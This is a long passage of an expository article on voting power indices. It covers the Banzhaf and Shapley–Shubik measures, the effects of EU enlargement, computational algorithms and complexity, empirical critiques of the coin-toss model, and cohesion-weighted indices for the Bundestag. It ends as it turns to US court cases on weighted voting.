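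|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 12.21% | 1.5 |
| France | 15.18% | 10.08% | 1.4 |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.21% | 1.1 |
| Netherlands | 3.97% | 3.79% | 1.0 |
| Denmark | 1.32% | 2.39% | 1.1 |
| Luxembourg | 0.15% | 1.75% | 2.4 |
| Malta | 0.12% | 1.74% | 2.6 |

Citizens of medium-sized countries have the least influence. The population requirement favours citizens of large countries for the same reason that the Electoral College favours New Yorkers, and the requirement for a minimum number of states favours citizens of very small countries.

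In the first enlargement, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia would join. These six Western Balkan countries would add only 3.9 percent to the EU's population, but they would raise the number of states needed for a decision from 15 to 19. The largest members' indices would fall and the smallest members' would rise, although every current member's share of the population and of the seats would shrink. In 1976, Steven Brams and Paul Affuso named this kind of rise the paradox of new members.

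In the second enlargement, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia would also join. The population would be 14.5 percent larger than today, but a decision would need only one more state than after the first enlargement. Every current member's index would be lower than today. Germany's would fall from 12.21 to 10.08 percent and Poland's from 6.21 to 4.91 percent. Ukraine would rank fifth with 5.40 percent, just ahead of Poland. By the square-root law, a Ukrainian citizen would have about three quarters of a German citizen's influence.

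These are changes in shares of totals that differ between a Council of 27 and one of 36, so describing them as gains and losses of power, as Kovács and colleagues do, can be misleading. In their results for blocs, France and Germany have a combined share of 22.29 percent when they vote separately and 18.35 percent when they always vote together. By 2-efficiency, the bloc's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two countries' values, so they lose no influence by voting together. Their share falls because the other members' values rise.

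## Computing the value for many voters

Each of the Council's 27 members can join 2^26 coalitions of the others, about 67 million, and a computer can check them all in seconds. But the number of coalitions doubles with every extra voter. In the US Electoral College, with 50 states and the District of Columbia, it is 2^50, or about 10^15. A computer that checked a billion coalitions a second would need 13 days for each state. For the International Monetary Fund, with about 190 members, the number has more than 50 digits.

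Listing only the winning coalitions that would lose if any member left is also impractical. Matsui and Matsui report in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that the Electoral College of the 1990s had more than 51 trillion of these.

### Counting coalitions by their votes

In a weighted voting game, whether a coalition is a swing for voter i depends only on how many votes it has. It is therefore enough to know how many coalitions of the others have each total, and a polynomial called a generating function can store these counts. Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez (2009), in *Generating functions*, trace its use for the Banzhaf value to Brams and Affuso, in the 1976 article that named the paradox of new members. The method has three steps:

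1. Multiply together the factors (1 + x^wj) for every voter j except i.
2. Add up the coefficients of the powers of x from q − wi to q − 1. The sum is i's number of swings.
3. Divide by 2^(n−1).

In the multiplication, each factor contributes either 1, which leaves voter j out, or x^wj, which brings j in. Each coalition therefore produces one term, and the exponent is its number of votes. For the last voter in [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the product is

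(1 + x^4)(1 + x^3)(1 + x^2) = 1 + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6 + x^7 + x^9.

The last voter has one vote, so only the coefficient of x^5 counts. This coefficient is 1 because only one coalition, the voters with 3 and 2 votes, has a total of 5. The last voter therefore has one swing and a Banzhaf value of 1/8.

A program can count the coalitions without the algebra. It stores the number of coalitions with each vote total from 0 to q − 1 and adds voters one at a time. When it adds a voter with w votes, the new count for k votes is the old count for k plus the old count for k − w.

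| Voters included | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The list has q entries and each voter requires one pass through it, so the work of computing one voter's value grows in proportion to nq, written O(nq). For the Electoral College, with a quota of 270, that is about 14,000 additions per state instead of 10^15 checks. Matsui and Matsui report that a program of this kind took a few minutes on a late-1990s workstation to compute every state's Banzhaf value and two other indices. California, with 54 electoral votes, had 18 times the votes of a 3-vote state and about 20 times the Banzhaf value (0.466 compared with 0.023).

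Computing the Shapley–Shubik index also requires the number of voters in each coalition, because the index's weights depend on coalition size. In 1962 David Cantor tracked this number by adding a second variable, y, and using factors (1 + y × x^wj), so that the power of y is the number of members. The same method works for the Council's double majority, where the power of y is the number of states in favour.

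### All voters at once

Repeating the calculation for every voter takes O(n²q) steps. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) reduced this to O(nq) for all the voters together, and *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduced it further to O(n + q log q). The 2025 paper also reduced the bound for the Shapley–Shubik index from O(n²q) to O(nq log q).

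A formal power series is a polynomial that can have infinitely many terms, which makes division possible. Kakimura and Terai multiply the factors of all n voters once, then divide by one voter's factor to find that voter's value. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the numbers of coalitions of all four voters with 0 to 5 votes are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Their running totals are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9. The number of swings of a voter with w votes is the last running total, minus twice the total w places earlier, plus twice the total 2w places earlier, and so on with alternating signs until there are no earlier totals. The first voter has 9 − 2 × 2 = 5 swings, the second has 9 − 2 × 3 = 3, and the third has 9 − 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 3. The last has 9 − 14 + 10 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 1, as before.

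This takes about q/w operations for a voter with w votes, and one calculation covers all voters with the same number of votes. Even if every weight from 1 to q − 1 occurred, the total would be about q/1 + q/2 + q/3 + ..., which grows like q log q. The initial multiplication is equally fast because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the fast Fourier transform, a standard way to multiply long polynomials, lets us convert the sum back quickly.

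These bounds treat every addition as a single step, whatever the size of the numbers. The counts can have about n binary digits, so Kakimura and Terai note that the true running time can be n times longer. This applies to the older methods too, so the comparison between them stands. (Kakimura and Terai divide the number of swings by 2^n, so their index is half the Banzhaf value.)

### Why the problem is still hard

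Computer scientists nevertheless classify the calculation as hard. In *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui (1998) proved that even deciding whether the last voter has any swing is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No known method solves any of them quickly in every case.

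The proof starts from an NP-complete problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. Each number becomes the votes of one voter, an extra voter gets one vote, and the quota is one more than half the sum of the numbers. The extra voter has a swing exactly when some of the numbers add up to half the sum. In [8; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], the last voter has some influence because 5 + 2 = 7. In [8; 5, 3, 3, 3, 1], the last voter is a null player because no group of the other numbers adds up to 7. A fast method for finding null players would therefore also quickly determine whether a list can be divided equally.

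Matsui and Matsui use a similar construction to show that deciding whether the largest voter has a higher value than the second largest is NP-complete. But it is easy to decide whether all the voters have the same value. They do exactly when, for some k, the k smallest voters together reach the quota and the k − 1 largest do not. In Walther's example [100; 99, 98, 2], the two smallest voters together have exactly 100 votes and the largest has 99, so all three have the same value.

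Finding the exact number of swings is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) considered a voter choosing between two games, such as an airline deciding which alliance to join. They proved that deciding which game gives the voter the higher value is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of a very large set of possibilities pass a quick test. The question belongs to PP because the coalitions from both games can be combined into one set, where a coalition from the first game passes if it is a swing and a coalition from the second passes if it is not. More than half pass exactly when the first game has more swings. The result also holds for the Shapley–Shubik index.

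The hardness results don't contradict the generating-function method, whose running time grows with the size of the quota. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and a number grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write it. For a 30-digit quota, the method would need a list of about 10^30 entries. The hardness proofs rely on numbers this large. One common construction gives each part of a logical formula its own block of decimal digits, so the weights for even a modest formula have hundreds of digits.

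Real voting bodies rarely have weights like that. The members of the International Monetary Fund have about five million votes between them, so a simple majority takes roughly half a billion additions for one member's value, which a computer can easily do. If the weights are very large but the voters are few, one can use an algorithm by Bettina Klinz and Gerhard Woeginger, cited by Kakimura and Terai, that takes O(n² × 2^(n/2)) steps regardless of the weights. This is still exponential, but it roughly doubles the number of voters that a computer can handle.

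### Changing a voter's power by removing others

When Britain left the European Union, every remaining member's Banzhaf value could change. Kaczmarek and Rothe study how hard it is to cause such a change deliberately. They prove that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether someone can lower a given voter's value by removing other voters, up to a given limit, while leaving the quota unchanged. The problem is also NP^PP-complete if the aim is to keep the value from rising or to keep it exactly the same. NP^PP is the class of problems where a computer that gets instant answers to questions in PP can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is a list of voters to remove, and checking it means comparing the voter's values before and after the removal.

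The proof turns a logical formula into a game in which each variable has two voters, one for "true" and one for "false". Removing one voter of a pair fixes the variable, and the number of remaining swings depends on how many settings of the other variables satisfy the formula. Kaczmarek and Rothe had already shown in *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) that control by adding voters is equally hard, for both the Banzhaf value and the Shapley–Shubik index. For deletion, it is still unknown how hard it is to raise a voter's Banzhaf value or keep it from falling, and all the questions about the Shapley–Shubik index are open.

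Kaczmarek and Rothe present the result as protection against manipulation, since modern software solves many NP-complete problems in practice but cannot cope with problems this hard. The protection is weaker for ordinary councils, because their weights are small enough that the generating function makes every proposed deletion quick to check, which puts the problem back in NP. Finding which single departure from a council of 27 would hurt a given member most takes only 26 calculations.

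### Estimating the value from random coalitions

Sampling works whatever the weights are, and even for simple games without weights. To estimate a voter's value, toss a coin for each of the others, check whether the resulting coalition is a swing, and repeat. The proportion of swings estimates the value. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to find how many coalitions are enough. For the estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples k must satisfy

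k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 sampled coalitions. The formula does not include the number of voters, so 20 voters require as many samples as 2,000. An error of 0.01 is small relative to California's value of 0.466, but it is almost half the value of a state with three electoral votes. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples, so getting within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

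The bound tends to prescribe more samples than needed. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on simulated games with 10 to 13 voters, few enough to calculate the values exactly. In one game with 12 voters, they allowed up to 5 percent of estimates to miss by more than 0.05, but only 0.009 percent did. In most of the games where they tried fewer samples, a quarter of the prescribed number was enough.

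They also proved that, without randomness, a method that can only check whether particular coalitions win needs a number of checks that grows like 2^n/√n to always get within a certain small multiple of 1/√n of the true value. With fewer checks, it could not distinguish a null player from a voter who has swings only among the unchecked coalitions. Even a randomised method needs exponentially many checks to reach exponentially small errors.

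### One sample for every voter

Bachrach and colleagues draw a separate sample of coalitions for each voter. Estimating the values of all 51 members of the Electoral College to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence that every estimate is that accurate, takes about 38,100 coalitions per member, or 1.94 million in total.

Equal weights make most of this work unnecessary, because every simulated vote gives information about all 51 members. In each simulated vote, a coin is tossed for every voter, including the one whose value is wanted, and the winning side is recorded. A voter's chance of being on that side is (1 + B)/2, where B is the Banzhaf value, so B can be estimated as twice the proportion of votes in which the voter was on the winning side, minus 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 152,000 simulated votes in total. This is four times the sample for a single member, because each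 vote is less informative about any one of them. It is still only about a thirteenth of the total for separate samples.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) calls the general version of this idea, which works for any cooperative game, maximum sample reuse. The method samples from all possible coalitions with equal probability. For each player, it subtracts the average worth of the sampled coalitions without that player from the average worth of those with the player. As in the least-squares fit, each player's presence is independent of the others', so this difference estimates the player's Banzhaf value.

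This simple subtraction does not work with the Shapley weights. In the common-standard model behind them, a coalition that contains player i is likely to contain many other players, so the difference between the two averages would include the others' contributions. The method requires players to join independently. If everyone joined with probability 0.6, one sample would still work for all the players, but it would estimate a semivalue other than the Banzhaf value.

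The saving is largest when each coalition takes a lot of computation to evaluate, as in *Data Banzhaf*, where the players are training examples for a machine-learning model and evaluating a coalition means training a model on it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses sample reuse to correct a faster approximation of how parts of a model's input affect its output. For one simple kind of classifier, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an exact method that, like the generating function, needs more computation as the weights get larger.

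### Finding weights that give the wanted values

The designers of a council face the reverse task. They know how much influence each member should have, such as influence proportional to the square root of its population, and must find voting weights and a quota that produce it.

Often no such votes exist, because a small body has few possible voting rules. With three voters, every weighted voting game has one of only four normalised Banzhaf indices, apart from the order of the voters: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A council that wants to divide influence 50, 30 and 20 percent has to accept a different division, such as the 60, 20 and 20 percent given by [3; 2, 1, 1]. Larger bodies have many more possible rules and can usually get closer to a target.

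If a weighted voting game has the wanted Banzhaf values, no other simple game has both the same value for every voter and the same number of winning coalitions. C. K. Chow proved this in 1961 while studying electronic switches. The values alone do not identify the game, since each voter has a value of 1/2 in both [2; 1, 1] and [1; 1, 1].

The proof first converts the Banzhaf values into counts of winning coalitions. Every winning coalition without voter i still wins when i joins, and the winning coalitions with i that do not arise this way are i's swings. Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez use this to show that i's number of swings is twice the number of winning coalitions that contain i, minus the total number of winning coalitions. The Banzhaf values and this total therefore determine how many winning coalitions contain each voter. These counts are called Chow parameters, a name some authors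 also use for the Banzhaf index.

Now take a weighted game with whole-number votes, and give each coalition a score equal to its votes minus (q − 1/2). Winning coalitions have positive scores and losing ones negative, so the winning coalitions together have a higher total score than any other collection of coalitions. But the total score of a collection depends only on how many coalitions it has and how many of them contain each voter. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] there are 7 winning coalitions, and the four voters belong to 6, 5, 5 and 4 of them, so the total is

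4 × 6 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 − 5.5 × 7 = 14.5.

If a second game had the same counts, its winning coalitions would have the same total score. Only one collection of coalitions reaches that total, so the two games would have the same winning coalitions.

This argument proves that the counts belong to only one game, but it gives no method for finding the weights. Using each voter's number of swings as his weight works only for some games. It works for [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], where the swings are 5, 3, 3 and 1, and [7; 5, 3, 3, 1] has the same winning coalitions. It fails for an example from Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez, [30; 28, 16, 5, 4, 3, 3]. There the first voter wins with any one of the others, and the other five can win together without him. He has 30 swings and each of the others has 2. With these numbers as weights, the other five would have a combined weight of 10, so he could meet any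 quota they could meet, even alone. Correct weights are much more even, for example [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

A designer therefore usually has to work by trial and error, choosing weights, calculating the values, adjusting the weights of members whose values are too high or too low, and repeating. Each round requires calculating all the values again, which is quick when the weights are small. When the weights are very large, even checking whether a proposed game gives exactly the desired values can be hard, because it means counting swings. Słomczyński and Życzkowski's square-root proposal for the Council avoids most of this search, because the designer has to adjust only the quota.

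## Objections to treating all coalitions as equally likely

Every calculation so far gives each coalition the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each voter decides by tossing a fair coin. Game theorists, statisticians and judges have objected to this assumption.

### One large voter among many small ones

Weber objects that the Banzhaf value rests on conflicting beliefs, since each voter supposes that he alone stands exactly in the middle. He thinks this conflict explains why, when a few large voters face many small ones, a tiny change in the votes or the quota can make a large voter's Banzhaf value jump.

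Suppose one voter has 10 percent of the votes and n small voters share the other 90 percent equally. The large voter decides the result when the small voters in favour fall short of the quota by no more than 10 percentage points. If each small voter decides by tossing a fair coin, those in favour have 45 percent of all votes on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from this average, is 45/√n points, or 1.5 points with 900 small voters.

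| Quota | Small voters' yes votes that let the large voter decide | Banzhaf value with 900 small voters | Limit of the Banzhaf value | Limit of the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 50% | 0.999 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 55% | 45% to 55% | 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 60% | 50% to 60% | 0.0005 | 0 | 1/9 |

At a 50 percent quota, the average of 45 lies in the middle of the range, so the large voter almost always decides. At 60 percent, the average lies well outside the range, so he almost never does. The Shapley value instead gives all voters a common probability t of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The small voters in favour then have about 90t percent of the votes. This total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, so it falls in the 10-point range with probability 10/90, or 1/9, at any of the three quotas.

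Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, sets out the general rule for the Banzhaf value, which Dubey and Shapley proved in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. Let the small voters have α votes between them. As their number grows and even the largest of them shrinks towards zero, almost exactly α/2 of these votes go to each side. Each large voter's value therefore approaches his value in the game among the large voters alone,

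[q − α/2; w1, ..., wm].

In the example, this game is [5; 10] at a 50 percent quota, so the large voter wins alone, and [15; 10] at a 60 percent quota, so nobody can win. If there are two large voters with 30 and 10 percent and the quota is 51 percent, the game is [21; 30, 10]. The large voters' Banzhaf values tend to 1 and 0, while their Shapley values tend to about 0.417 and 0.083. *Values of Large Games, I* proves that the Shapley value always has such a limit and gives a formula for it.

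The two measures can therefore differ greatly in how much power they assign to large voters. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) studies the ratio of large voters' share of power to their share of votes. This ratio has a small upper bound for the Shapley–Shubik index but no upper bound for the Banzhaf index. For example, suppose one voter has 1 percent of the votes and a million small voters split the rest equally. At a 50 percent quota, the large voter has almost all of the normalised Banzhaf index, about a hundred times his share of the votes, while his Shapley–Shubik index is about 1/99.

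In one of Weber's examples, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, small voters have 10 votes between them, and the quota is 55. The game among the large voters is [50; 40, 30, 20], so the second and third have exactly enough votes to win together. If the first voter takes a few votes from the small voters, fewer small votes can help the other two, and they can no longer win without him. If he gives a few votes to the small voters, any two of the three large voters can win.

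| First voter's votes | Normalised Banzhaf indices of the three | Their Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below 40 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Exactly 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 |
| Slightly above 40 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

These are the limits as the number of small voters grows. At exactly 40 votes, the sum of the small voters' values grows without bound, so the large voters' shares of the index shrink to zero. Weber calls such a point a pitfall and notes that a large voter could gain on the normalised index by sacrificing votes. But the first voter's unrescaled value falls from 5/8 to 1/2 when he gives up votes. The drop to zero, like the donation paradox, is an effect of rescaling.

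The unrescaled value still jumps, from 1/2 to 3/4 for the first voter. A single consistent model in which everyone tosses a fair coin produces the same jump, because thousands of independent tosses almost always split nearly evenly, which makes the small voters' total very predictable. The jump therefore doesn't require the inconsistent beliefs that Weber blames for it.

This predictability is a more serious problem than the one Weber diagnosed, because it makes the limit depend on the coins being exactly fair. Weber's theorems also cover small voters who each vote yes with some other probability t; tα then replaces α/2 in the reduced quota. If t is 0.56, the small voters' yes votes in the first example make up 50.4 percent of all votes, enough to pass a proposal at a 50 percent quota without the large voter. The large voter's chance of deciding then tends to 0 rather than 1. At a 60 percent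 quota, raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the limit from 0 to 1.

Leech's study of British companies is the best defence of the jump, since a large holding can give control if the other shares are widely scattered. At Securicor, the largest shareholder had 31.6 percent of the votes and a normalised Banzhaf index of at least 0.93. At Bulgin, the largest shareholder had 31 percent but a rival had 22 percent, and the largest shareholder's index was between 0.37 and 0.55. These figures are ranges because Leech could not observe how many people held the remaining shares.

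This uncertainty matters much more for smaller holdings. The largest shareholder of Berisford had 5.8 percent. His index was 0.08 if the unobserved shares were in blocks of 0.25 percent, but 0.53 if they were spread among infinitely many people. Leech interprets the evidence on corporate control as showing that a holding below 15 percent almost never gives control, so the figure of 0.53 probably exaggerates this shareholder's power.

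The jumps also depend on a few voters being much larger than the rest. Penrose conjectured in 1952 that the values become proportional to the votes as the number of voters grows, and Leech reports that this is nearly true of the US Electoral College and of the EU Council under the Treaty of Nice. He argues that the number of voters matters less than how fragmented the votes are. He measures fragmentation by the Laakso–Taagepera index, the reciprocal of the sum of the squared vote shares. One voter with 10 percent of the votes keeps this index below 100 however many small voters there are.

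### Do electorates behave like coin tosses?

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on election results. A single vote decides a two-party election only if the other votes are tied, or nearly so. The chance of this is roughly the probability density of one party's vote share at one half, divided by the number of voters. The density measures how tightly the possible results cluster around a tie.

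If each of n voters decides by a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the vote share is 1/(2√n), so large elections should nearly always be very close in percentage terms. The probability density of the vote share at one half then grows in proportion to √n. Dividing it by n gives a voter's chance of deciding the election, which is proportional to 1/√n, as in Penrose's square-root law. But if large elections are no closer than small ones, the density does not depend on n, and a voter's chance of deciding falls in proportion to 1/n.

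In large electorates, a voter's chance of deciding the election can be much smaller under a model based on forecasts than under coin tosses, which make all coalitions equally likely. Suppose forecasters expect a party to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points. With 10,000 voters, a voter's chance of deciding is about 0.001, compared with 0.008 under coin tosses. With a million voters, it is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0008.

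To test which model fits better, Gelman and colleagues looked at how the winning margin, as a share of the vote, varied with the size of the electorate, n. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to n raised to some power. The power is −0.5 if votes are like coin tosses and 0 if size makes no difference. For state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. At that power, an electorate four times as large has margins about 20 percent smaller, compared with 50 percent smaller under the coin-toss model.

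They found the same pattern in five other sets of elections:

- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- national elections in Europe, 1950–98

Gelman and colleagues excluded contests from these five sets if the losing party got less than 10 percent of the vote. Every fitted power was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They summarise the results as a power of about −0.1, which makes a voter's chance of deciding the outcome proportional to 1/n^0.9.

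Their explanation is that voters respond to the same events. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a state or country, and adding more voters doesn't average out the swing. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have varied only about a sixth as much as Vermont's.

A simulation supports this explanation. Gelman and colleagues took presidential votes by congressional district and shifted each year's results so that the national average was a tie. They then shuffled the districts at random into artificial states, which also removed the state and regional swings. The fitted power was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 predicted by the square-root law.

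Penrose held that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. If votes grew with the 0.9 power of population instead of its square root, the larger nation would have about 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes proportional to population, which would give it 100 times as many, are basically fair. They hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power because proportional votes are easier to explain.

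Banzhaf's results for the Electoral College change just as much if we keep his figures for the power of each state's bloc but replace the square root of the state's population with its 0.9 power. A New Yorker's voting power falls from 3.312 times that of a District of Columbia resident to 0.96 times, and from 1.8 times that of an Alaskan to about a third.

This calculation still treats the blocs' votes as coin tosses, an assumption that would also fail if opinion swung across several states at once. Gelman and colleagues therefore report estimates from a forecasting model that allows for national, regional and state swings, covering the presidential elections from 1952 to 1992 except 1968. In these estimates, a voter's chance of deciding the presidency hardly depended on state size. It was slightly higher in the smallest states, which have at least three electors however few people live there.

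The evidence is strong enough to reject the square-root law as a description of real electorates. It is less informative about the Banzhaf values of council members, because the data come from popular elections, not votes among delegates.

### The a priori defence

Defenders of the value had already answered critics who found it unrealistic. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a priori voting power, which a voter gets from the decision rule alone, from actual voting power, which also depends on the voters' preferences and alliances. A constitution usually outlasts the parties and alliances of the day, so its designers have good reason to study the rule separately. Gelman and colleagues accept this point. Utah and Massachusetts have less influence on presidential elections because they are far from the national median, but nobody proposes giving them extra electors to compensate.

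Ignoring preferences does not by itself make all coalitions equally likely. The usual extra assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Max Albert rejected this principle in a 2003 attack on the study of voting power, and also argued that the theory does not apply to real life. Felsenthal, Machover and Leech responded in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, where Felsenthal and Machover defended the theory against both arguments.

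In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003), Leech argues that the approach is much more general than Albert supposed, because it studies a voting system through its possible outcomes. In a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, he also says that he does not need the principle of insufficient reason. He reasons that every member has the right to vote either way, so an analyst should count every outcome the members could produce. But this right shows only that each outcome is possible, not that a unanimous vote and an even split should have the same weight.

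The principle of insufficient reason has a similar gap. *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, a contribution to a debate about the European Union, objects that the results depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world. With five voters, one analyst might treat all 32 sets of yes-voters as equally likely, which gives a unanimous yes a probability of 1/32. Another might treat the six possible numbers of yes votes, from 0 to 5, as equally likely, which gives a unanimous yes a probability of 1/6. If the second analyst also treats all sets of the same size as equally likely, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is that voter's Shapley–Shubik index. Two analysts who know nothing about the voters' preferences can therefore get different measures.

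Gelman and colleagues also argue that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally. A model with national and regional swings can treat every voter alike and still make some combinations much more likely than others. It is as a priori as the coin-toss model, in that it favours no party or voter.

The a priori defence therefore works better for some uses of the value than for others. Coin tosses are a reasonable fixed standard for comparing two rules, as when a planner asks whether a reform creates a null player. They are a much less reasonable basis for setting the votes of countries in proportion to the square roots of their populations, because that recommendation depends on how electorates of different sizes behave. Gelman and colleagues found similar behaviour in every electoral system they examined.

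An a priori measure also does not reflect some inequalities that matter to voters. The political theorists Ingham and Kolodny point out that it does not distinguish members of a persistent minority from other voters. Suppose two of three voters always agree and the third always opposes them. Under majority rule, all three have a Banzhaf value of 1/2, although the third never wins and never casts the deciding vote. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* calls for a unified approach to a priori and actual power, and shows that some measures designed to capture strategic behaviour are generalisations of the Banzhaf measure.

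### Coalitions that are unlikely to form

In the Bundestag, the Banzhaf value gives the same weight to a coalition of the far-right AfD and the Left as to one of the SPD and the Greens. Pitz and Ferraz replace the equal weights with weights based on cohesion, a number κ(S) that says how well the members of coalition S fit together. When party i joins S, its marginal contribution has the weight

κ(S with i)^b / Σ κ(T with i)^b,

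where the sum runs over all coalitions T of the other parties. The exponent b sets how strongly cohesion matters. If every coalition is equally cohesive, all the weights are 1/2^(n−1) and the result is the Banzhaf value. In a second version, Pitz and Ferraz multiply each cohesion term by the Shapley weight for the size of S, so that equal cohesion gives the Shapley value.

Pitz and Ferraz prove that these formulas are the only ones that satisfy their axioms, and they checked the proofs with Lean. The axioms include linearity, symmetry and the null player property. The most important one requires the ratio between two coalitions' weights to equal the ratio of their cohesion scores, raised to some power. The Shapley version has a similar axiom that also includes coalition size. Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that these axioms already assume the form of the answer. The theorems therefore give little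 independent reason to use powers of cohesion rather than some other increasing function.

For the Bundestag, Pitz and Ferraz placed the parties on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, using a 2019 survey of experts. The Left is at 1.43, the Greens at 3.24, the SPD at 3.62, the CDU/CSU at 6.14 and the AfD at 9.24. A coalition's cohesion is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between its two most distant members. The CDU/CSU and the SPD are 2.52 apart, so their cohesion is 1/3.52, or 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the AfD and the Left.

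They also considered a cordon sanitaire, in which all other parties refuse to work with the AfD, by giving zero cohesion to every coalition that includes the AfD and any other party. Their published results use the Shapley version with b = 1, rescaled to add up to 1. The last two columns apply their Banzhaf formula to the same positions.

| Party | Shapley–Shubik index | Shapley version with cohesion | Shapley version, AfD excluded | Banzhaf version with cohesion | Banzhaf version, AfD excluded |
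|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 0.400 | 0.436 | 0.545 | 0.420 | 0.557 |
| AfD | 0.233 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| SPD | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.319 | 0.211 | 0.288 |
| Greens | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| Left | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.085 |

Excluding the AfD changes the figures greatly, while ideological distance alone has only a slight effect. The SPD, the Greens and the Left have only 269 seats between them, so no majority is possible without the CDU/CSU once the AfD is excluded. Pitz and Ferraz find that most of the CDU/CSU's gain remains even when b is close to 0, where distance has almost no effect and the gain comes from the exclusion.

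In the Shapley version, the SPD has more power than the AfD, which Pitz and Ferraz explain by the SPD being closer to the CDU/CSU. In the Banzhaf version, the AfD is ahead even though the SPD is just as close to the CDU/CSU, because the weights on each party's coalitions have to add up to 1. The SPD fits well with the Greens, but the two together are far from a majority. This cohesive losing coalition takes up much of the SPD's total weight and leaves less for the coalitions in which its votes matter. The AfD has no close partners, so it loses less weight in this way. A party can therefore lose measured power by being close to a party with which it cannot form a majority.

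The results also depend on cohesion scores that the analyst supplies. Pitz and Ferraz illustrate this with the Bundestag elected in 1980, where any two of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the liberal FDP had a majority. When they move the FDP from 5.5 to 6.5 on the scale, to represent its turn to the right in 1982, the SPD's index in the Shapley version falls from 0.285 to 0.218 without any change in seats. They present this as a strength, since the FDP did switch partners that year. But they chose the positions knowing what had happened, so the example does not test whether the method can predict such a change.

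The indices also depend on how the analyst groups the parties. In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, if the other groups exclude both the far-right National Rally and the left-wing alliance NFP, the remaining groups have 243 of the 289 seats they need, so every index is zero. If the analyst splits the NFP and excludes only its radical party, La France Insoumise, along with the National Rally, the remaining groups have 367 seats, and the moderate left has the highest index, 0.384.

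Defenders of equal weights can also argue that parties unlikely to govern together may still vote together, which is all that membership in a coalition requires. The AfD and the Left would never form a government, but both may vote against the same government bill. Cohesion weights are therefore more convincing as a measure of power over who governs than of power over individual bills. Even for that purpose, they describe a particular parliament at a particular time rather than assess its voting rule.

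### From New York's courts to the Supreme Court

American judges have had to decide whether theoretical voting power matters in law. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered plans by Washington and Saratoga counties to replace equal votes for towns of very unequal size with weighted votes. In Washington County, each supervisor would have one vote for every 279 residents of his town, up to 15 votes, and larger towns would have more than one supervisor.

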